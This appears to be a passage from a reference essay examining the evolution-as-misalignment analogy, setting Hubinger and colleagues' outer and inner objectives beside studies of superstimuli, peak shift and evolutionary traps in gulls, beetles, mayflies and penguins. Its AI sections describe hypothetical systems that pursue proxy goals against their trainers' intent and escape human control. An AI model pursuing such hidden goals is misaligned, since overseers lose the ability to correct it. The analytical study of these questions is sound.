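# Superstimuli, contraception and new goals: which human departures from genetic fitness are evidence of inner misalignment?

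## What does it mean to say that evolution failed to align humans?

Researchers who worry about the goals of advanced AI systems often cite human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured the human ancestors who left the most descendants, and those descendants now eat ice cream, use contraception and write poetry. Some writers conclude that evolution failed to "align" humans. They mean that people ended up with goals other than reproductive success, and they warn that AI training could go wrong in the same way. The comparison applies machine-learning terms to evolutionary biology, so it is hard to judge without knowing some of both.

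### Fitness and its proxies

The standard is inclusive genetic fitness, meaning an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Relatives count because they carry many of the same genes. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a sister, who has a 50% chance of sharing with her sibling any given genetic variant that differs between people. A man who helps his sister raise two children she would not otherwise have had therefore does as much for his genes, on average, as a man who fathers one more child himself. Behaviour that harms the individual can also raise inclusive fitness. A worker bee tears its body apart when its barbed stinger comes loose in an intruder, but the psychologist Steven Pinker points out in *Against Nature* that the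 queen it defends carries copies of the genes for that stinger, and the genes spread through her.

Few animals could represent their genetic fitness, let alone calculate it before each meal. They instead seek proxies, things they evolved to want because seeking them used to raise fitness. For example, people get hungry and like sweetness because ancestors who ate sugary food in autumn stored fat, survived the winter, mated in spring and had offspring in summer. This history explains why a hungry person wants dinner, but it isn't part of what the person wants.

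Sexual desire has the same structure, and people confuse the two levels more easily in this case. The linguist Derek Bickerton objected to calling birds adulterous because birds that mate outside the pair are usually trying to make babies, while human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker replies that no bird is trying to make babies, because birds don't know where chicks come from. They want to mate, and that desire spread because mating led to chicks. Human adulterers' desire has the same origin, and they differ only in knowing about conception and taking steps to prevent it.

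Yudkowsky illustrates the general point with a screwdriver in a companion essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. The designer's intention explains why the screwdriver exists, but the screwdriver doesn't contain that intention, and a Phillips-head won't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Taste buds didn't even have a designer. They exist because many generations of ancestors liked sugar, ate it and reproduced. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make its owner want more of the same food, and where cheap chocolate is plentiful, it may now lower its owner's chances of having children.

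According to Yudkowsky, selection left humans with proxies rather than a plain desire for fitness because brains learned from rewards for millions of years before any brain could plan far ahead. A reward had to be something close to the behaviour it reinforced, such as a sweet taste. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had, which took a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around one abstract aim. Nobody even had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which supplied much of the vocabulary for the AI side of the comparison, offers a second explanation, that pursuing fitness directly would take more computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason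 that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who feels pain can react without that reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, and both are arguments from plausibility.

### Organisms that carry out adaptations

Biologists who study behaviour had argued over much of this before anyone applied it to AI. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, gave one of the fullest statements of the view that AI writers later borrowed. They define an adaptation, roughly, as an inherited design that spread because it dealt with some recurring problem in ancestral environments better than the available alternatives. On this view, an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", with its present surroundings as the input. Two years later they wrote, in a sentence quoted by the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, "Individual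 organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness ..." The wiki illustrates this with taste: if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Tooby and Cosmides's own example is the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated boys and girls grew up together in small groups from their earliest years. As adults, they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides favour the explanation that this results from a mechanism that evolved to prevent inbreeding. Among ancestral foragers, the children someone spent their first years with were mostly siblings, so early familiarity was a reliable cue of kinship, and the mechanism dampens later desire in response to it. Kibbutz children had the same early familiarity with children who weren't their siblings, so the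 mechanism dampened their desire too. Whether this avoidance helps or harms anyone's fitness today has no bearing on why it happens.

Tooby and Cosmides wrote against colleagues who looked for the fitness benefit of behaviour in the present, which they call the correspondence or adaptiveness program. They cite the anthropologist Donald Symons, who had been making similar criticisms. They also quote Austin Hughes, who held that any biological explanation of widespread human behaviour must lie in what the behaviour contributes to inclusive fitness now. Robin Dunbar suggested that varied social strategies express one underlying rule, something like rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. If Dunbar were right, people would have an internal goal quite close to fitness. Tooby and Cosmides reply that present conditions cannot have caused a design that already existed when those conditions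 arrived. Where behaviour still suits the modern world, it does so because the modern world happens to resemble the old one in the relevant respect. This is hard to fault as a point about causes, but only observation can settle how often the resemblance holds.

Pinker wrote for a general magazine and credits Symons, Tooby and Cosmides with the argument. He begins by listing behaviours that are hard to explain if the brain is a fitness maximizer. People use contraception, adopt unrelated children and take vows of celibacy. They watch pornography when they could be looking for a mate, go without food to buy heroin, put off having children for the sake of a career, and "eat themselves into an early grave". Pinker finds it strained to explain these behaviours by hidden benefits, such as celibates helping to raise more nieces and nephews. He gives two reasons why the behaviours are unsurprising.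 Genes build the brain but cannot control behaviour from moment to moment, and for 99 percent of human existence that brain served foragers in small nomadic bands.

Pinker argues that the theory of natural selection, properly read, never predicted that people would maximize their fitness, so he does not conclude from any of this that evolution failed. Tooby and Cosmides go further and call it an error to treat the "goal" of evolution as a goal that organisms have or ought to have. The evolutionary psychologists use these observations to explain behaviour, while the AI writers treat the same observations as a record of something going wrong. This requires a standard that the organism could fail to meet, and the vocabulary for that came from machine learning.

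### Outer and inner objectives

Engineers set up a training process that adjusts a modern AI system's internal numbers until its outputs score well, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Hubinger and colleagues noticed that this process, which is a kind of search, might produce a system that also searches for ways to achieve something, and that the two searches could have different targets. They call the training process's target the base objective and the system's target the mesa-objective. This report uses the plainer terms outer objective and inner objective. The outer objective is the quantity by which a selection or training process favours some systems over others, and the inner objective is the goal that the resulting system pursues. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) repeats their definitions almost unchanged.

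The paper puts the relation in a formula. Write O for the outer objective, I for the inner one, θ for the system's parameters, π for its policy (its way of acting) and E for an expected value:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[I(π | θ)]

Training selects the parameters θ* that produce the behaviour scoring best on O. The inner objective I appears only on the right-hand side of the formula, where the system uses it to choose how to act (the formula assumes that the system chooses optimally). Two systems that behave alike throughout training therefore get the same score, even if their inner objectives differ.

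For example, suppose an agent is trained to navigate mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate as well as before but walk past the doors to the red objects. The worry about inner misalignment is mostly that an agent will keep its skills but use them to pursue a different goal from the intended one.

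Reward misspecification and plain error can both look like inner misalignment from outside. In an example of inner misalignment from Hubinger and colleagues, programmers reward a robot for clean floors, but it learns the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. That goal also produces clean floors until the robot discovers the soil in a potted plant. If the programmers had instead rewarded the robot for the amount of dust it collected, emptying the flowerpot would earn reward, and the fault would lie in the reward. This is usually called reward misspecification. (Hubinger and colleagues call a gap between the outer objective and what the programmers intended an "outer alignment problem".) A robot that has the goal of clean floors but knocks over the plant while sweeping has made a plain error, because its goal is right and only its execution is faulty.

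In the biological analogy, inclusive genetic fitness plays the role of the outer objective, and whatever people actually pursue that of the inner one. The definition requires only a criterion of selection and not that anybody intended it, which partly answers the complaint that evolution has no goals. It also means that fitness cannot misstate a programmer's intentions, because there was no programmer. Hubinger and colleagues use the analogy themselves, giving the decision not to have children as a possible example of human goals diverging from fitness. They add in a footnote that they do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny, and offer it as an illustration and, "to some extent", an existence proof.

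### The argument from evolution

Others have put more weight on the comparison. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made it central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would by default escape human control and threaten human survival. Soares summarized the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that small deviations from what the trainers want in a system that is still weak can become very large once the system is more capable. The argument has roughly the following steps.

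1. Natural selection favoured some human ancestors over others by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not pursue fitness. They pursue proxies for it, such as sweet food, sex and status.
3. In ancestral conditions the pursuit of those proxies raised fitness. Now that people have far more control over their surroundings, it often does not.
4. AI training likewise selects systems by how they behave, and does not write a goal into them directly.
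5. So an AI system that behaves well in training may be pursuing proxies of its own, and with more power over its surroundings it may pursue them at the expense of what its trainers wanted.

The literature on adaptations supports the second premise, and Soares defends it separately in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The fourth is a claim about engineering that no fact about humans can establish. The familiar examples bear on the third, and the book uses several kinds without distinguishing them.

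According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book observes that selection for calorie-rich food produced taste buds that favour sugar, fat and salt, yet people often prefer ice cream to honeyed and salted bear fat, which has more calories. Some people even choose sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) applies the sucralose example to AI, suggesting that a trained system may end up with a strange preference that it can best satisfy by pursuing something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. In *A lot of people want kids*, a supplement on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares group "tasty foods, or sex without reproduction" together as things that people took up as soon as technology offered them. They predict that AI systems will invent things that are to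 friendliness what birth control is to genetic fitness.

Readers of the book also mix different kinds of examples. The Astral Codex Ten review explains the metaphor with contraception, vows of celibacy, pornography and fentanyl, and in the same passage lists people who want to discover quantum gravity or reach Buddhist enlightenment. All of these examples support the claim that nobody could have predicted modern human wants from the rule of natural selection. But premise 3 requires people whose goals have diverged from fitness, and the examples differ a good deal in how they bear on that. Ice cream supplies large amounts of the calories that made sweetness worth seeking. Sucralose provides sweetness without the calories, and contraception allows sex without conception. Discovering quantum gravity is not obviously a substitute for anything a forager sought.

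### Three kinds of departure and four conditions

These differences suggest three kinds of case. The first is a superstimulus, an artificial or exaggerated cue that draws a stronger response than the natural cue. A cue is any feature that an organism detects and responds to, such as sweetness. The second is cue-outcome decoupling, in which a cue stays the same but no longer comes with the effect on survival or reproduction that accompanied it while the response to it evolved. The third is a novel goal, which people pursue for its own sake and which had no counterpart in the environment where their motives evolved.

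Sorting a case into one of these kinds does not settle whether it shows inner misalignment. The four conditions below are a test for that, reconstructed for this reference from the definitions in Hubinger and colleagues, who give no such list.

1. There was an outer objective: some process selected the organism, or its ancestors, by a definite standard.
2. The organism has a goal of its own, and that goal differs from the standard.
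3. It pursues the goal competently in conditions unlike those in which selection took place.
4. Neither error nor fresh training explains the departure.

Most writers on the subject assume that the first condition holds for humans. Some disagree because they think fitness belongs to genes, not to people. *Are humans misaligned with evolution* makes this argument.

The second excludes more cases than one might expect. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but has no goal, and according to Hubinger and colleagues, most organisms carry out ready-made responses without trying to achieve anything. The kibbutz case probably fails here too. The young adults ignored one another because a mechanism for recognising siblings had taken in a misleading cue, not because they were pursuing a rival to fitness. This creates a tension in the argument from evolution, because the more strictly one holds that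 humans merely execute adaptations, the harder it is to say that they have goals that could be misaligned. Tooby and Cosmides do allow that certain psychological mechanisms seek goals, in the sense that they regulate behaviour to bring about a state of the world that the organism represents internally. Whether a given human departure comes from such a mechanism or from a simpler response has to be argued case by case.

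The third condition, competence, distinguishes a creature that effectively pursues the wrong goal from one that is simply ineffective. The maze agent that walks past every blue door to reach a red object meets this condition, and so does a couple who plan ahead, visit a clinic and use contraception reliably for ten years. An animal that blunders about in an unfamiliar habitat does not meet it, no matter how much its fitness suffers.

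The fourth condition requires ruling out both error and fresh training. Someone who wants energy and eats sucralose thinking it is sugar has made a mistake, and would choose differently after reading the label. Error cannot explain the choice of a dieter who picks sucralose because of what the label says. Fresh training is harder to rule out, because people learn many of their tastes after birth from rewards in the modern world, and a taste learned that way may fit its most recent training well. Its distance from inclusive genetic fitness would then be poor evidence about the case that worries AI researchers, in which a system finishes training and keeps a goal after moving to an environment where the goal no longer fits.

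## Why does an exaggerated cue beat the natural one?

A superstimulus draws a stronger response than the natural cue. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who coined the term "supernormal stimulus" for such objects, found that newly hatched gull chicks pecked more at a certain kind of painted stick than at a parent's bill. This looks odd from the standpoint of natural selection, because the chicks depend on their parents for all their food.

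### Red rods, giant eggs and beer bottles

Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In a study published in 1950, Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of slightly altered model heads. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009) did so with a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. Her 31 incubator-hatched chicks were about a day old on average and had never seen a parent. They pecked the rod an average of 21.74 times in 30 seconds, about 27% more than the 17.13 times they pecked a flat card model of an adult's head.

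Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the angle of view explained the preference. A chick crouching in the nest would first see the bill from below, which makes it look narrow and the red spot look long, so a thin red rod might exaggerate what the chick is born expecting. Ross-Smith tested this with a card model of the head seen from below. It drew 16.23 pecks, no more than the head in profile. The explanation also fits poorly with black-headed and laughing gulls, whose chicks show a supernormal pecking response although the adults have no red spot.

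In another experiment Ross-Smith added the rod's features to the card head one at a time.

| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Card head | 10.41 |
| Card head, thin like the rod | 10.50 |
| Card head, long like the rod | 11.05 |
| Card head, red like the rod | 13.94 |
| Card head with three white stripes | 17.09 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.91 |

The effects of the features seem to add up. The extra pecks that each feature drew alone total 10.95, close to the rod's lead of 10.50 over the plain head. A chick that compared each object with a stored picture of its parent should not peck the rod more than the plain head, because the rod looks less like a gull than any of the heads.

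The rod's white stripes had the largest effect, but no gull has white stripes on its bill, so the textbook superstimulus is a poor fit for the usual description of an exaggerated natural cue. Ross-Smith suggests that the rod appeals to an inborn preference for food. Young gulls eat reddish, segmented worms, and in an earlier study by Conover and Miller, chicks peeped at realistic heads but stayed nearly silent while pecking at rods. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is instead an accident of the chicks' nervous system.

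The result also has limits that popular accounts leave out. When Ross-Smith ran the experiment in reverse, removing one feature at a time, most of the models shared several features with the rod. The chicks then pecked the plain head 20.09 times and the rod 21.95 times, but the difference was not reliable. She suspects that so many attractive models raised the general level of pecking. These experiments also compared the rod with a card model of the head, not a living parent. Flat models appealed mainly to the youngest chicks, while older ones pecked more at solid models and real heads.

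In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated and extended Tinbergen's related experiment on the colour of the spot. With the original design, they found, as Tinbergen had, that chicks preferred a black spot to a red one, according to a news report quoted on the photo page *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*. When they showed every colour equally often, which Tinbergen had never done, the chicks pecked more at red. Despite his original result, Tinbergen had come to describe red as the preferred colour, through small changes from one publication to the next. The abstract of ten Cate's historical paper, which Machteld (2013) reproduces, raises the possibility of "expectancy biases", meaning that Tinbergen's expectations shaped his account. His conclusion about red turned out to be right, but his published evidence did not support it. This criticism of the colour experiment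 does not affect the result with the rod.

Barrett's popular book *Supernormal Stimuli* describes birds that lay small, pale blue eggs speckled with grey but preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. A Harvard Gazette article about the book, *Playing on our instincts*, adds that the birds fell off the fakes while trying to incubate them. Neither account gives the number of birds or trials. However, Ross-Smith's review of the research literature lists supernormal preferences for egg size or colour in herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers, so the evidence comes from more than one species.

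The most famous superstimulus from outside the laboratory is a beer bottle, which nobody designed to attract beetles. In September 1981 two entomologists, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, were in Dongara, Western Australia, where male jewel beetles fly a metre or two above the ground looking for the large, flightless females. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes how they saw males landing on discarded 375 ml beer bottles and trying to mate with them. They then laid four bottles side by side on open ground. Within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males in all mounted the bottles. One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals, and KUNC (2013) quotes the entomologists' observation that the beetles "did not leave unless displaced by us".

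Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting from its small bumps, which resembles the reflection from the beetle's own pitted surface. Their trial shows that a bottle is enough to trigger mating behaviour and keep a male there. It is weaker evidence that males prefer bottles to females, because they had no female beside the bottles to choose instead.

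### Responses beyond the familiar range

A parent's bill never looks exactly the same twice, so an animal that responded only to exact copies of what it had met before would hardly ever respond. Animals instead generalize, treating a new stimulus much as they treat similar familiar ones. Shepard (1987) recalls Ivan Pavlov's finding that dogs that had learned to salivate at a bell that preceded their food also salivated at other sounds, and salivated more the closer the sound was to the original. A generalization gradient is a graph of the strength of the response against a measurable feature of the stimulus, such as pitch or size.

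Evolved responses generalize too. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, gives the example of a nervous system that could recognize only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or snakes in general. Natural selection can favour either one where rattlesnakes are the only snakes, and the difference appears only when another kind of snake turns up.

The same reasoning explains how a bird could prefer a giant egg to a normal one. Suppose the bird's ancestors encountered eggs within a certain range of sizes, along with smaller objects that were not worth incubating.

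1. Birds that sat more readily on the larger objects in this range left more young than birds that sat on pebbles.
2. A simple rule, "the larger the object, the stronger the urge to sit", produced the right behaviour across the whole range.
3. A more complicated rule with an upper limit would have produced the same behaviour, because no nest contained an egg half the size of the bird.
4. The two rules therefore did equally well, and selection had no way of favouring the one with the limit.
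5. An experimenter puts a giant plaster egg in the nest, and the bird with the simple rule climbs on.

Staddon (1975) pointed out in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* that selection cannot correct a response to cues that never occur. A preference for larger eggs may even be useful within the natural range, since studies that Ross-Smith cites found that gull chicks from larger eggs are bigger and in better condition.

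If this is right, animals should have preferences for features that their own species lacks, and some do. Ross-Smith's review gives two examples. Female least auklets, whose males have no crest, prefer males with an artificial crest like those of related species. Females of the frog *Physalaemus coloradorum* prefer mating calls with an extra sound at the end, which males of a related species make but their own males do not. Biologists call such preferences hidden, because nothing in the animal's normal life triggers them.

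Cuckoos fit the account less well. A cuckoo chick has a large, colourful gape and an intense begging call. Some researchers think these stimulate the host parents more than their own chicks do, though others dispute this. Hosts have met cuckoos for many generations, so selection has had the chance to correct the response. Perhaps a host that ignored large gapes would also neglect its healthiest chicks.

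Gull chicks respond strongly to stripes, yet gulls have not evolved striped bills. Ross-Smith proposes that an overstimulated chick would waste energy and might be slow to turn from the bill to the food. Adult gulls also respond to the red spot. *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that when researchers enlarged the spot on one member of a pair of yellow-legged gulls, its partner doubled its feeding effort. The spot's colour reflects the bird's health, which white stripes might not do.

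### Peak shift

Psychologists found a similar effect in animals' learned responses. In a 1959 experiment, H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit with one colour, but not when the light had a slightly longer wavelength. When he then tested them with a range of colours, they pecked most at a wavelength shorter than the rewarded one, and so further from the unrewarded one. This effect is called peak shift. According to a review abstract on the Behaviorist Book Club's site, theories of learning predicted it. Stevenson (1966) found it again with 24 pigeons. The rewarded light was 550 nanometres and the unrewarded one 574, and birds tested on colours around the rewarded one pecked most at 538 and 544.

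*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes the usual explanation, which combines two bell-shaped curves. Reward creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at the rewarded cue and weakens for cues on either side of it. Training without reward creates a tendency not to respond, centred on the unrewarded cue. The animal's behaviour depends on the difference between the two tendencies.

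For example, put the rewarded cue at 0 on some scale and the unrewarded cue at −1, and let the inhibiting curve be 0.6 times as tall as the exciting one. The strength of the response to a cue at x is then

r(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.6·exp(−(x+1)²/2)

| Cue (x) | Response r(x) |
|---|---|
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.01 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.13 |

The response peaks near x = 0.35, at a cue the animal has never met. At 0 the exciting curve is at its top and therefore almost flat, so a small step to the right reduces excitation very little. The inhibiting curve is falling steeply there, so the same step reduces inhibition a good deal. The response rises until the two effects balance. It is about 10% stronger at the peak than at the rewarded cue, although nothing in the training favoured 0.35 over 0.

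The shift depends on the two cues being close together. If the unrewarded cue sits at −3 instead, its curve has almost vanished at 0, and the peak moves only to about 0.02. This agrees with *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*, which notes that peak shift is most prominent when the cues are very similar. A known defect of the model is that it does not explain behavioural contrast, in which real pigeons often respond faster after this kind of training. Subtraction can only lower a response, so the peak with the original cues is 0.70, where reward alone would have given 1.

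A shift of this size also would not explain why a bird sits on a giant egg, because the response in the example has dropped to a fifth of its value at the familiar cue by x = 2. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) helps explain why some exaggerated cues still draw a strong response. It reviews experiments from ethology and psychology, on animals from insects to humans, and finds two main shapes of gradient. When a change rearranges a constant amount of stimulation on the sense organs, as a change of wavelength roughly does, the gradient peaks close to the familiar cue, and the peak is not much higher than the response to that cue. When a change makes the stimulation more or less intense, the response often keeps rising with intensity, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one.

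A bigger egg covers more of the bird's retina, so size plausibly behaves like intensity. Rod width works differently. Ross-Smith's gull chicks pecked a 1 mm rod 13.30 times, a 3 mm rod 18.61 times and a 12 mm rod 15.66 times, so they preferred an intermediate width. Exaggerating a feature further therefore does not always strengthen the response, and an experimenter has to test several values to find out whether the response keeps rising or peaks.

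Ghirlanda and Enquist also concluded that peak shift and supernormal stimulation do not differ in principle. Psychologists had used "peak shift" for learned responses, and ethologists had used "supernormal stimulation" for inherited ones. If the two are the same, a superstimulus can work without special machinery in the brain, as long as the animal's response extends beyond the range of cues that shaped it and gets stronger in some direction beyond that range.

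Not all biologists have settled on this view. Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Endless forms of sexual selection*, complain of confusion over the terms "supernormal stimulus", "generalization" and "peak shift", and leave open whether pre-existing preferences are hard-wired or come from learning to tell things apart. The learned effect can also be small. In an experiment in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bumblebees responded about as often to a new colour on the far side of the rewarded one as to the rewarded colour itself, which the researchers call a relatively weak peak shift.

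### The dispute over human superstimuli

Barrett, an evolutionary psychologist at Harvard Medical School, applies the idea to much of modern life. She argues that animals meet supernormal stimuli mostly when an experimenter builds them, while people make their own. In an essay on her book, she says these range "from candy to pornography, from stuffed animals to atomic bombs". She also lists television, video games and speeches about menacing enemies. In her view, people's instincts developed to draw attention to things that were rare and necessary, and now respond to a glut of imitations. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Steven Pinker calls the concept essential to understanding how evolution affects organisms in artificial environments. A reviewer in Azure was less impressed and placed the book in a successful genre of pop science.

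Other writers have stretched the word as far. Yudkowsky's essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* applies it to video games that players could not stop playing even to eat or sleep. *The age of superstimuli* (2018) defines a superstimulus, roughly, as a set of sensory inputs with a large effect on thought or behaviour, "usually" because it amplifies something people evolved to respond to. Almost anything influential can qualify under this definition, because "usually" makes the amplification optional.

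Andreas De Block and Bart Du Laing criticized this way of talking in 2010. They observed that most evolutionary psychologists who write about human superstimuli rely on the framework of Tinbergen and his colleague Konrad Lorenz. (Barrett has the opposite complaint, that evolutionary psychologists have not used the concept.) In that framework, an animal had an inborn filter, the innate releasing mechanism, which recognized a simple feature called a sign stimulus and then set off a stereotyped sequence of behaviour, the fixed action pattern. A superstimulus was a sign stimulus that worked unusually well. Ethologists have since discarded most of these ideas, so someone who calls a product a superstimulus may be invoking the authority of an abandoned theory.

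Even the gull chicks fit the old theory badly. Ross-Smith found that they respond to a wide range of objects at first and quickly adjust with experience, which a fixed filter doesn't easily explain. De Block and Du Laing propose to restate the idea rather than abandon it. They would draw on newer research on how animals select stimuli, and ask which specialized mental mechanism handles a given kind of input.

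De Block and Du Laing also argue that exploiting a bias works differently in a species with culture, because people learn many of the signals they respond to. They quote Lorenz himself, who thought people respond to the colours of national flags through learned perception and not through an innate mechanism. They doubt even the standard example of overeating sweet and fatty food, which may result from how appetite is controlled and not from a preference for sweeter or fatter things. People can also respond by following a rule. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* reports that peak shift emerges under conditions that make it hard to use a rule. A person who has worked out that "the greener one wins" may pick the greenest light available, which would only superficially resemble a bird sitting on a giant egg.

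The criticism weakens the broad use of the word more than the case for the phenomenon. Ghirlanda and Enquist found the same gradients whether animals had learned or inherited their responses, so we can accept that exaggerated cues can beat natural ones without believing in innate releasing mechanisms. But under the gradient account, someone who calls a thing a superstimulus should be able to name the cue, say over what range of it the response formed, and show that the response is stronger outside that range. Barrett's longer list does not supply this. The huge eyes of some stuffed animals might qualify, since eye size is measurable and infants provide a natural range. It is much harder to say which ancestral cue an atomic bomb exaggerates. A bomb may well serve old motives such as fear of enemies, but that does not make it an exaggerated cue.

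### Cues and goals

An animal's preference for an exaggerated cue shows that its behaviour follows the cue rather than the outcome the cue used to predict. The experiments don't establish that the animal wants the cue, because at least three explanations fit the same behaviour.

Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne calls this a "mating error" and explains that males lose little from an occasional mistake because sperm takes little to produce. This description implies that the male is looking for a female and mistakes the bottle for one. But he may have no notion of a female and instead seek something brown, glossy and bumpy, in which case the bottle is exactly what he was looking for. Or he may seek nothing, and perform a mating routine whenever the right light reaches his eyes. The trial did not test whether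 he would choose a bottle even with a real female nearby. If he would, the bottle would be an evolutionary trap on any of these readings, because he would be preferring an option that lowers his fitness to a better one within reach. His refusal to leave while ants bit him is consistent with all three readings, since it could reflect a false belief, a strong desire or a routine that the biting didn't interrupt.

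These differences matter for the argument from evolution because inner misalignment requires that an organism have a goal of its own that differs from fitness, and that its behavior not be the result of error. This rules out a beetle that acts on a false belief, and also one that runs a routine, since it has no goal. Only a beetle that seeks the glossy brown thing for its own sake would qualify. Similarly, if Ross-Smith is right that gull chicks take the rod for food, then a chick that pecks at the painted wood is acting on a mistake.

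To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change what the animal knows and see whether its preference persists. An animal that mistakes the object for the real thing should lose interest once it can tell them apart, while one that is after the cue should carry on. This is hard to test in a beetle, but researchers can ask people. Someone who buys a stuffed animal with enormous eyes knows that it is not a baby. Barrett advises people to recognize a supernormal stimulus and then exercise self-control, which would hardly be necessary if recognition ended the attraction. Mistaken identity therefore cannot account for most of the human cases. But a persistent attraction is not always a goal, since a person can know exactly what something is, feel drawn to it, and want the attraction to go away.

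## What is different when the cue stays the same and the outcome is cut off?

A gull chick that prefers a striped red rod to its parent's bill is responding to a cue that no gull provides. An ordinary cue can also mislead an animal if it no longer leads to the outcome that made it worth following. Young African penguins travel to feed in cold water that is rich in chlorophyll, because sardines and anchovies are normally plentiful there. The water is still cold and rich in chlorophyll, but overfishing has left far fewer fish in it.

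Ecologists class both mistakes as evolutionary traps but distinguish their mechanisms because a measure that frees animals from one kind of trap may not work on another.

### What counts as a trap

Animals often rely on cues to decide where to live, when to breed or what to eat. When people suddenly alter the environment, a formerly reliable cue may stop predicting a good outcome, and animals that keep following it survive or reproduce less well (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002, *Ecological and evolutionary traps*). Biologists already used the term "ecological trap" for a poor choice of habitat. The paper introduced the broader term "evolutionary trap", which covers any decision that an animal makes using cues.

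An animal is in an evolutionary trap only if a better option is available. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) point out in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap* that animals that settle in poor habitat because they have nowhere else to go are just taking the best option they have.

The evidence for traps was thin for a long time. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, set three requirements. Researchers must show that animals prefer one habitat to another or like both equally, that survival or reproduction differs between the two, and that the animals do worse in the habitat they prefer or like just as much. Of 45 papers that claimed to document a trap or were cited as doing so, only eight measured preference acceptably and five met all three requirements.

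The most common shortcut, in 18 of the papers, was to count animals or nests and treat crowding as a sign of preference. But a crowded habitat may be the less preferred one, because dominant animals can drive others out of the best habitat. Even the 1972 study that first described an ecological trap failed the test, because it didn't measure whether ducks preferred to nest among gulls. It found that ducks nesting there hatched plenty of young and then lost many of them. Robertson and Hutto also warn that a choice that lowers breeding success in one season may still raise it over a lifetime.

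### Three ways a trap forms

According to Robertson and Hutto, a trap can form when the cue becomes more attractive while the value of the option (its effect on survival and reproduction) stays the same, when the value falls while the cue stays the same, or when both changes happen together. Ecologists often say that cue and outcome have become "decoupled" in all three cases. In the narrower sense, cue-outcome decoupling covers only the second case, where the cue has not changed.

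Mayflies on roads are the best-documented case of a more attractive cue. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarized light that its surface reflects, and lay their eggs there. Some asphalt also polarizes light horizontally, and very evenly. In field experiments published in 1998, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics showed that such asphalt can attract mayflies much more strongly than a pond or stream, which makes it a superstimulus for them. None of the eggs laid on it hatch. This was one of only two studies in the review that assigned treatments at random, and it measured the insects' choices directly.

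For African penguins, the cue has stayed the same while the value of following it has fallen. Robertson and Blumstein report that the South African population has shrunk by 5.6% a year since 1978, and they count the trap as one contributor to the decline. When the authorities closed some areas to fishing as an experiment, chicks survived better and were in better condition, and population growth rose by as much as one percentage point a year. This shows that the penguins need more fish, but it is only indirect evidence about the trap, because the misguided journey is made by older juveniles rather than chicks.

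Robertson and Hutto's example of this mechanism is weaker. Chestnut-collared longspurs, small songbirds, arrived just as early in fields of an introduced plant as in native vegetation, but they lost more nests to predators there and their nestlings grew more slowly. However, the study was unreplicated, and the new plant may have changed the birds' cues as well as the habitat's value. The Applied Ecologist's *Ecological traps in urban aquatic ecosystems* (2015) describes a clearer example, a restored wetland where flooding killed many insect larvae, so the plant that the larvae eat became a sign of poor habitat.

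Indigo buntings show both changes at once. These birds prefer forest edges, and Weldon and Haddad (2005) created habitat patches with different amounts of edge. Older males, which can usually claim the places they want, held territories in the patches with more edge and were more likely to return to them in later years. Birds in those patches raised fewer young, presumably because edges also attract nest predators.

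Robertson and Hutto call a trap "severe" if animals prefer the worse habitat and "equal-preference" if they like both habitats equally. The mayflies are in a severe trap, and the longspurs are in an equal-preference trap.

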